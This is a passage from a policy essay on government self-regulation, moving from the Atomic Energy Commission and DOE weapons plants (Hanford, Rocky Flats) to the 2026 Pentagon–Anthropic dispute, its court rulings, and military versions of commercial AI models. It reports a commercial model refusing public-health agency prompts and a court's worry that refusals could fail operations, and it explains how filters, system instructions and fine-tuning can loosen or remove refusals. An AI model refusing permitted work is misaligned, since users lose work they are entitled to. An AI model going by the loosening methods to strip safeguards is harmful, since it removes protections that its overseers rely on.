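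The AEC tightened its rules within months, in effect by limiting the heat a reactor could generate. But news of the tests got out, and the secrecy hurt the agency more than the results did. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". Walker quotes a student who had just heard a debate between a radiation expert from an AEC laboratory and one of the agency's critics: "Dr. Bond sounds good but we can't believe him. He works for the government."

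Walker, who was the official historian of the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, thinks the AEC's safety staff deserved more credit than they got. They imposed some requirements against the industry's wishes. In 1968, most plants released less than three per cent of the radioactivity the rules allowed in liquid waste. But outsiders couldn't easily tell a well-judged safety decision from a convenient one, because the same commissioners were responsible for both safety and the industry's growth. This double role probably reduced the credit the AEC got for its good decisions, as well as encouraging bad ones.

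Critics had long compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but the final push to split the AEC came from the oil embargo of 1973–74. During the embargo, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could focus on licensing nuclear plants, presumably hoping to speed up the process. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

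About 1,970 AEC employees went to the NRC and 6,320 to the research administration. The weapons plants and most of the government laboratories also went to the research administration, and kept the power they had held since 1946 to regulate their own nuclear and worker safety. The reform thus separated promotion from regulation for private companies' reactors but changed little where the government itself was the operator.

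### What self-regulation produced

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for weapons from 1944 until the late 1980s. Its 177 underground tanks still hold more than 50 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste, and roughly a million gallons have leaked into the ground. In December 1949 the plant's staff deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air in a secret military experiment. People living downwind did not learn of it until 1986, when the Energy Department published thousands of pages of old records. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station was front-page news within days, though Walker cites an estimate that it released only 14 or 15 curies of radioactive iodine.

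Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear bombs. After a fire there in 1969, independent scientists took soil samples and found plutonium beyond the plant's boundary. The AEC then traced much of it to leaking drums of waste.

On 6 June 1989 agents from the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The Energy Department already knew of serious problems there. In a 1986 internal memo, one of its officials had called some of the plant's waste facilities "patently illegal". In 1992 Rockwell International, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to ten environmental offences and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although some grand jurors had wanted them to. Prosecutors could pursue Rockwell because it was a private company, but they had no comparable way to punish the department, which owned the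 plant and set its production targets.

U.S. Treasury's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts the Energy Department's liability for cleaning up after the whole nuclear programme at $538.6 billion on 30 September 2025, down from $544.5 billion a year earlier. The figure leaves out sites that nobody yet has a feasible way to clean.

The figure is also uncertain. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Financial Statement Audit*, the accounting firm KPMG approved the department's 2025 accounts except for the clean-up estimates at Hanford and three other sites. GAO, the audit office of Congress, thinks the department could save up to $210 billion at Hanford by setting more of the site's less radioactive waste in grout, a material like cement, instead of using more expensive treatments.

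Self-regulation did not cause the whole liability. Producing plutonium quickly creates a lot of dangerous waste under any regulator, private chemical companies also dumped waste freely before the 1970s, and the sum includes buildings still in use. Rocky Flats is better evidence against self-regulation, because the offences there took place after Congress had passed modern environmental laws, and the department's own staff had warned it. Konisky and Teodoro found modest gaps between public and private bodies, but they studied plants that reported openly to an outside regulator. The weapons plants show that the gap can be much larger without such oversight, though nobody can say how much larger, because no private company made plutonium on its own account.

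### Why outsiders could not force the plants to comply

Secrecy was the first obstacle to outside oversight. *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (Jones, 1999), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that an advisory committee set up by the Energy Department in 1995 concluded that officials had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny. Until 1984 the department also maintained that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from the federal hazardous waste law. Two environmental groups then sued over a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a federal court ruled that the waste law applied.

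But even where a law applied, the government might not have to pay for breaking it, because under sovereign immunity nobody can sue a government for money unless it has agreed to be sued. Ohio tested this rule after contamination at the Fernald uranium plant, when it sought $250,000 in penalties from the Energy Department. The department fought the claim to the Supreme Court, although the sum was trivial for it. By then the two sides had settled everything except the penalties.

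In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled for the Department of Energy, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). Congress had told federal plants to obey the clean-water and hazardous waste laws, but Justice David Souter wrote for the court that Congress had not clearly agreed to fines for past violations. A judge could still order a plant to stop polluting and fine it if it disobeyed.

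This distinction gave federal plants a reason to wait. Suppose a plant saves $1 million a year by leaving its waste untreated, and the state needs five years to discover this and get a court order. A private company could face a fine larger than the $5 million it saved. The federal plant would owe no fine if it complied from the day of the order, although it might have to pay for the clean-up. In Konisky and Teodoro's model, public and private bodies face the same penalty, so the model understates the advantage of a plant with this immunity.

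The EPA could not fill the gap. In 1987 a senior Justice Department official, Henry Habicht, told a House subcommittee that executive agencies may not sue one another. The argument is that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who should settle disputes between agencies, and that a court needs two genuinely opposing parties. Wilson and Rachal had expected this obstacle ten years earlier. Some dispute this view because the Supreme Court has occasionally decided cases between parts of the federal government. But the Justice Department represents most agencies in court, so its opinion largely settled the matter in practice. The EPA therefore had to negotiate with the Energy Department, though it could have sued a private polluter.

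### A board that can only recommend

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee the weapons plants. It has five seats, its own technical staff and inspectors at the main sites. Its *Fifth Annual Report to Congress* (1995) describes the Board's role as giving advice and recommendations to the President and the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary must respond publicly to each recommendation, but may reject it with reasons. The Board cannot fine a plant, close it or refuse it a licence.

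The Board's power therefore comes from knowing what happens inside the plants and making it public. A Secretary who rejects a well-founded public warning will look very bad if an accident follows. This can work quite well if the Board has enough information and members, but recently it has been short of both.

The department narrowed the Board's access to its sites and records in 2018, and Congress responded by strengthening the Board's legal right to them. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the Board's chair wrote to Congress in the summer of 2026 that the department was still withholding unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), an article on an anti-nuclear campaign site, adds that only one of the Board's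 five seats was filled that August. The Board therefore lacked the quorum it needs to make formal recommendations. The article blames both Democratic and Republican administrations for the empty seats. Congress had given the Board a right to information but no means of enforcing it, and the executive branch could prevent the Board from making formal recommendations by not appointing members.

### Letting the states impose fines

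The Federal Facility Compliance Act, passed in October 1992, less than six months after the Ohio ruling, had more force. It let states fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste law, including for past violations. It also let the EPA issue orders to other federal agencies under that law, after giving them a chance to discuss the matter. The Act exempted the Energy Department for three years from fines for storing mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, but required it to submit plans for treating the waste during that time.

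This is the only one of the remedies that clearly changed the possible penalty for disobedience. A state environment department doesn't answer to the President, and it serves voters who live beside the plant. But the Act covered only hazardous waste law. The Ohio ruling still applied to water pollution, and federal appeals courts later disagreed about whether states could impose punitive fines on federal facilities for air pollution. The states also gained no general power over radioactive material, so a state could fine the Department of Energy over the solvents in a drum of mixed waste, while the Department still set the rules for the plutonium in the same drum.

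### The plan for full outside regulation

In 1993 the Secretary of Energy, Hazel O'Leary, proposed going much further and ending the department's self-regulation. Her advisory committee wrote that contamination and clean-up costs were "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". The department's under secretary, Grumbly (1996), told the Safety Board that the committee wanted existing agencies to regulate essentially every aspect of nuclear safety at the department's sites. The likely choices were the NRC for nuclear safety and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for worker safety. Both could have imposed binding requirements, and the NRC could also have withheld licences.

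The department then backed away over the next six years:

| Year | The Energy Department's position |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Will seek outside regulation of worker safety |
| 1996 | Will phase out self-regulation over ten years |
| 1997 | Will first run a two-year trial at selected sites |
| 1999 | Will not seek legislation, because of costs and unresolved issues |
| 2002 | "Neutral", pending another study |

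The trial simulated outside regulation at a few sites. The NRC found no serious safety problems and thought that two of the three facilities it examined could be licensed immediately. Bill Richardson, who was Energy Secretary by then, decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. His argument has some merit, since inspectors who find nothing serious haven't shown that they would make a site safer. But OSHA's inspectors found 75 violations at Oak Ridge alone and classed 54 of them as serious. GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) had also warned that the trial included no high-risk, complex or defence facilities, so the department was testing outside regulation where it was least likely to be needed.

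The department's cost estimates were also weak. It warned that NRC rules might cost its Berkeley laboratory an extra $75 million to dismantle two old particle accelerators. Jones found that the laboratory had always planned to dismantle them, that the true cost was about half that amount, and that the NRC had already said it would probably allow a slower schedule. The department also included $4 million for alarms at Oak Ridge that the NRC had said it would probably not require.

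Congress tried again, asking for a plan to move only the ten science laboratories to outside regulation. Jones (2002), in *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories*, complained that the Department of Energy had responded by proposing more studies. The contractors who ran the laboratories wanted the change, provided the department cut back its own oversight. Battelle, the largest contractor, spent a third to a half less on environment, safety and health, as a share of total costs, at its private laboratories, which already had outside regulators, than at those it ran for the department.

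Jones also found that Britain and France let outside regulators oversee parts of their nuclear weapons research. Secrecy evidently doesn't prevent this, since a government can give the inspectors security clearances.

The plan failed, and the department still regulates most of its own nuclear safety. In 2008 GAO found that the department's internal oversight office had too little independence. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, GAO counted 205 high-hazard nuclear facilities, at least 31 of which had operated for long periods without meeting the department's own nuclear safety requirements. O'Leary's promise depended on her successors agreeing with it, which is the danger Stokey describes.

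### Changes to the separation in 2025 and 2026

The NRC's separation from the promoters of nuclear power lasted about fifty years without a serious reversal, but it is now weaker. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within eighteen months of an application. The next month he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. During the government shutdown that October, the NRC suspended normal operations, but a notice on its website said that work under the order would continue, along with essential health and safety functions. In June 2026 the NRC proposed looser procedures for licensing nuclear materials, to speed up the deployment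 of nuclear technology (Edwards 2026, *Proposed NRC Rule Seeks to Accelerate Nuclear Energy Tech Deployment*).

The Energy Department meanwhile gained a larger role in approving private companies' reactors. The Atomic Energy Act lets the department authorise certain reactors built on its behalf without an NRC licence. Another order of May 2025 used this power to create a pilot programme for privately developed test reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of having at least three running by 4 July 2026. The department was therefore judging the safety of reactors it was also trying to start by a deadline, as the AEC had done in 1956. The companies would still need NRC approval for ordinary commercial plants. A Senate committee told the department to work with the NRC's licensing authority and not to circumvent it, in a passage reproduced by the Energy Communities Alliance,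 a group of local governments near the department's sites. The committee also asked for thirty days' notice of such agreements.

Supporters of these changes have a real complaint. By the administration's count, only two of the reactors that the NRC has approved since 1978 have gone into commercial operation. Excessive caution also does harm if utilities burn coal or gas instead. But Walker's history suggests that the NRC was not the only reason so few reactors opened, because utilities stopped ordering new plants after 1978 as costs rose and public support fell.

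None of this required repealing the 1974 Act. The President changed the NRC's deadlines and membership, and the Energy Department used an exemption already in the law. Staff cuts have also weakened the department's oversight of its own contractors. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026) reports that the number of federal employees at Hanford fell from 305 to 209 in the 2025 fiscal year. Tellico got its exemption through a recorded Senate vote, but a government can weaken a regulator through dismissals, vacancies and deadlines with much less public argument.

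### Where the comparison with AI fails

The government owned the bomb plants, the designs and the plutonium, and for years no company could lawfully compete with it. In AI, private firms have the best models and most of the experts. A government that wants a secret AI system will usually start from a commercial one, so outsiders can test a closely related system, which nobody could do with a plutonium plant. The firms' lead also gives a government a reason to be lenient with its suppliers, and the AEC hardly had such a reason in its weapons work. The AEC's dealings with the reluctant utilities of the 1950s resemble this more closely than Hanford does.

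Harm from AI can also be harder to measure and trace. Plutonium stays in the soil, where an independent chemist can measure it and often trace it to a particular plant. If a government's AI model helps someone break into a computer network, or gives an analyst bad advice, the harm may occur thousands of miles away and leave no sign of which system contributed. No official could estimate the liability for such harm with even the modest accuracy of the Hanford clean-up figures.

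Pressure on the weapons plants came largely from people who lived near them, and Ohio could sue over Fernald because the plant was in Ohio. A classified AI programme may have no neighbours who could show a court a comparable injury, so a law modelled on the 1992 Act, allowing fines on federal AI projects, might give states little to enforce. The Energy Department's AI work, the Genesis Mission, is based at laboratories with known addresses, but a model's effects may reach beyond those sites.

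## The Pentagon's AI contracts and its dispute with Anthropic

The Energy Department owned its weapons plants, so no supplier could restrict how it used them. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, instead gets its frontier AI from private companies that attach terms of use. Early in 2026 it insisted that Anthropic drop two of its terms, and Anthropic refused. The department, which was the customer in this dispute but also the authority that decides which suppliers are safe, then declared the company a security risk and barred it from defence work.

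### What the companies agreed to in July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department didn't say which missions the workflows would serve.

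The public learned little more for over a year. The awards were "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*, notes that the government does not have to list such agreements on its public spending website. The Intercept, a news site, had to sue for the paperwork. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of it, much of which is heavily redacted.

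The companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from combat and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. These prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the department's classified networks. All four agreements also had an "information sharing" provision, which set up a two-way exchange between the company and the department.

The companies were also to run "risk forecasting" exercises, predicting the dangers of their own future models so that those dangers would not surprise the department. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest in a passage reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. She would prefer independent assessors. A company selling a model has a reason to play down its dangers, but developers know the most about their unreleased models.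 The department probably needs both their forecasts and somebody else to check them.

### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Valinsky reports in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network until early 2026.

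Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, so it would probably never have found out if the Pentagon had broken them in a classified operation.

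In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform for staff. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, which a developer is well placed to judge. His case on surveillance was more legal than technical. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold travel records, camera footage and purchase data on millions of people but lack the staff to combine them. A model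 could use them to build a profile of each person without anyone collecting new records. Whether the government should do this is a political question, in which Anthropic has no special expertise.

The department objected mainly that a supplier would have a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to phone the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company did not try to stop it. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

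### The ultimatum and OpenAI's agreement

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If he did not, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to have in military systems and the second that it was too important to do without.

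Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hours later OpenAI signed an agreement for the classified network. It appeared to have won similar protections, but The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* found important differences in the wording. The terms compare roughly as follows:

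| | Anthropic's final position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | A contractual ban on mass surveillance | A stated principle against domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | None without human oversight | "Human responsibility" for the use of force |
| The company's means of control | The contract | Its own technical safeguards, cloud networks only, its engineers working beside officials |

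Oversight means that a person takes part before the weapon fires, whereas responsibility can be assigned afterwards by an inquiry. OpenAI's phrase also explicitly covers autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), so the company evidently did not rule them out.

In a leaked staff memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", which seems too harsh. OpenAI gave up the right to prohibit lawful uses, but it may have gained a better view of what its models do, since its engineers would be on the project. Keeping the models in the cloud would also make them hard to use in a drone that has lost its connection. However, descriptions of these safeguards come largely from Altman and press reports. The safeguards also depend on OpenAI's ability to keep them when the department objects, and OpenAI would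 be in a weak position to do so after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

### One exclusion under two laws

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Congress wrote both to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but they define the risk differently, and challenges to designations under them go to different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
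|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence provision drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the department may do | Exclude the supplier from purchases for national security systems | Remove the product from its systems and from contractors' work for it |
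| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went well beyond both laws. It would have barred a defence contractor from using Claude to answer customers' emails, even if the emails had nothing to do with the military. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised the order.

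### The California rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation. In August, she ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

The government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo, dated the first working day after Hegseth had announced the decision. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The model doesn't change by itself, and the department tests each new version before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might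 secretly sabotage a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do this if they wanted to. Anthropic differed from them in that it had asked questions and argued in public.

She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and that within weeks the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials would have been unlikely to do either if they really expected sabotage.

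The department had also skipped the safeguards in the law. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters to the committees didn't mention any. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. He said a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for assessing AI suppliers, but the regulation had not changed.

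Lin wrote that the department was free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic, but that a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors were an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power".

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then fighting Iran, and the military was using Claude in that war even after the talks had collapsed.

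In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Their decision rested on the word "manipulate". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that under the 2018 law it didn't matter whether the motive was hostile. They accepted that the California court could reasonably find no bad motive, because the older law's wording suggests hostile intent more clearly.

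Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority's practical worry was that an over-restricted model might stop working unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. This worry has some basis. The two limits were contractual, but Anthropic also trains the government version of Claude to behave in certain ways, and nobody can list in advance every request a model will refuse. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

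But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands. OpenAI's safeguards also restrict what its models do, so on the majority's reading they might qualify as manipulation too. The National Law Review article suggests that the government could even designate an online software provider because the provider can cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the words around it. Otherwise, she thought, the government could designate any contractor that insisted on terms the government disliked.

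The rulings on the two statutes are compatible, since the statutes differ, but the courts disagree about free speech. The D.C. majority found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute. The department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. Lin concluded from the continued negotiations that officials wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and would then have quietly made a deal. The ultimatum supports the majority, because Hegseth tied the threat to a contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal. The best support for Lin's view is the announcements themselves, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and politics but described no security flaw.

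On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing and said the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November.

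### Replacing Claude

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. Oracle soon joined them. The agreements allow "lawful operational use".

Several of the companies said that the military would not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to TechSpot. The department replied that such uses would be illegal anyway, and asked the companies to trust its oversight. If the department is right about the law, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted it very little in practice, and the dispute would have been mainly about who interprets the limits in doubtful cases. Writing the limits into the contract would give Anthropic some say in that, while under an "all lawful uses" clause the department's lawyers decide,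 at least until someone goes to court.

Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude by September, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. The supplier might have fallen behind its competitors, and that risk is a good reason to use more than one. It would have justified the May agreements even if Anthropic had accepted every term.

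The switch took time, however. The department had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, and that deadline had passed when Michael spoke. He said that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. He had a strong incentive to say so, and no published tests are available for comparison. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to those systems' lack of features such as AI agents, not to the models available there.

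Having several suppliers also makes each one's conditions easier to ignore, because the department can give the work to a competitor. Open models, such as the Nemotron models covered by the agreement with Nvidia, further weaken suppliers' bargaining position because the department can inspect and modify them itself. If it can retrain a model to remove a refusal, it may not need the developer's help.

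### Who should decide on lawful military use

Supporters of the department argue that elected leaders should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut the defence budget, but the public has no similar power over Amodei. They add that if every company wrote its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to remember which model they could use for which task. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

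Amodei accepted much of this, saying publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Their positions are close enough that an ordinary contract or cancellation could have settled the matter. The argument from democracy explains why the department should not have to accept Anthropic's terms, but it is a much weaker justification for punishing the company for offering them, particularly as the department had bought Claude on those terms and had been happy with it.

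The case for Anthropic is that, where few laws apply, a supplier's terms may be the only limit from outside the government. This limit was weak, though, because Anthropic had no way to check that the department complied and had already given up most of its restrictions during the talks. A company's terms can also change with its management or its need for money, so Congress would be a better source of lasting limits on surveillance.

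But the terms were also useful in a way that didn't depend on enforcing them. Because Anthropic refused openly, the public learned that the department was insisting on contracts with no exception for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It would not have learned this from a supplier that quietly agreed. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's statements to the press as one reason to treat it as a risk, and penalising that kind of disclosure probably does more harm than losing the two clauses.

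The punishment's deterrent effect on other companies is harder to judge. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The other developers' acceptance of "all lawful" terms is weaker evidence of deterrence, because Hegseth had said before the designation that no other supplier had raised such concerns, so they may simply have wanted the business.

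Anthropic survived and went public in November at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It had estimated in court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers. Losing that share would ruin a small company that sold mainly to the military, so smaller suppliers have more reason to fear the case than Anthropic's direct rivals do.

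### The department as buyer and rule-maker

An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can bargain or leave. The department could also threaten to declare the supplier a danger to the country, and it used that threat in the negotiations. Michael both negotiated the contract and wrote the risk assessment, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and judged their safety. The regulation assigned the assessment to a different official, which should have kept the two roles separate. But that official also worked for Hegseth, and the department bypassed the rule without amending it.

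On CNBC in November, Michael still described the risk as a buyer would. He said Anthropic was a supply-chain risk because its terms of service ruled out things the department needed, such as weapons development and battle-management software. These restrictions are broader than the two limits Anthropic was defending when the talks collapsed. The D.C. Circuit has held that the 2018 law allows a designation on such grounds, so the department can treat an unwelcome contract term as a security threat unless the full court disagrees.

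Anthropic could sue the government, an advantage the EPA lacked in its dealings with the weapons plants. Lin's ruling protected the company from the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. But the courts left the department able to keep Claude out of its own systems, because it had used two statutes and needed to win on only one. Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the case was about Anthropic's conduct rather than the government's.

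The department excluded Anthropic to be rid of two restrictions on its own conduct, even though this meant giving up the only model on its classified network during a war and spending months replacing it. This suggests that it would also resist a regulator who tried to impose similar restrictions. Its willingness to accept the disruption isn't evidence of the government's credibility, because it wasn't enforcing a safety rule against itself. Outsiders still can't see most of what the replacement suppliers agreed to. The Intercept has obtained one contract for OpenAI's work on the classified network, and in September it was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

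## Military versions of commercial AI models

The companies that replaced Anthropic on the Pentagon's networks don't always supply the same models that the public uses. They or the department can change a model before military staff use it. Developers publish safety test results for their commercial models, but these may be a poor guide to how a military version behaves.

### Hosting and modifying

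Hosting a model means running it on a network that meets the government's security rules. The host does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers. The host may still connect the model to other material, which it can use in its answers without any change to the weights. According to the Department of War, its version of Google's Gemini retrieves documents and uses Google Search to make its answers more reliable.

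Much of what people call military AI is probably just the hosting of commercial models. Fortune (2026) describes a handful of infrastructure companies that help agencies run off-the-shelf models on secret data without exposing it. Nicolas Chaillan, founder of the AI platform Ask Sage, estimated that this market was worth about $2 billion.

A developer or agency can also change what the model will do, usually in one of these ways:

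| Change | How it works | What happens to the published safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The model receives a hidden text before each conversation, for example that its users are military staff doing authorised work | Tests of what the model is able to do still apply, but it may refuse less often |
| Removing or loosening filters | Separate programs normally block some requests and answers; the operator turns them off or makes them less strict | Tests of the model alone still apply, but tests of the whole product don't |
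| Fine-tuning | Further training on chosen examples changes the weights | Refusals, honesty and abilities all need new tests |
| Training on classified data | Training changes the weights using secret material | Everything needs new tests, and the tests themselves may be secret |

Fine-tuning is hard to assess because it can have unintended effects. Even training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so inspecting the training data is not enough, and somebody has to test the finished model.

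### What the Pentagon uses

The Pentagon's main AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Department of War added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, versions of the OpenAI and xAI models. By then, according to the department, more than 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million staff had used the platform. All three products are authorised at Impact Level 5, which *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data.

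It is hard to tell how far ChatGPT Mil differs from the public version. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) said that engineers had made it "separate from the commercial model". That could mean a different model or the same model on separate computers. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) calls it a custom version with safeguards that support "all lawful uses". According to iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*, OpenAI also agreed to remove many of its usual restrictions on users while keeping some guardrails. This suggests looser filters or different instructions, but it doesn't rule out fine-tuning. OpenAI's announcement did not list the removed restrictions.

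The department spent months on security testing before the launch. A former official told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment for such a model, while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. These tests are important, but they don't measure what the model will help an authorised user do. A model on a perfectly secure network could still explain how to make a nerve agent. The risk is probably modest for GenAI.mil's intended work, such as planning, logistics and paperwork. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov they did not want to use the platform's models for combat.

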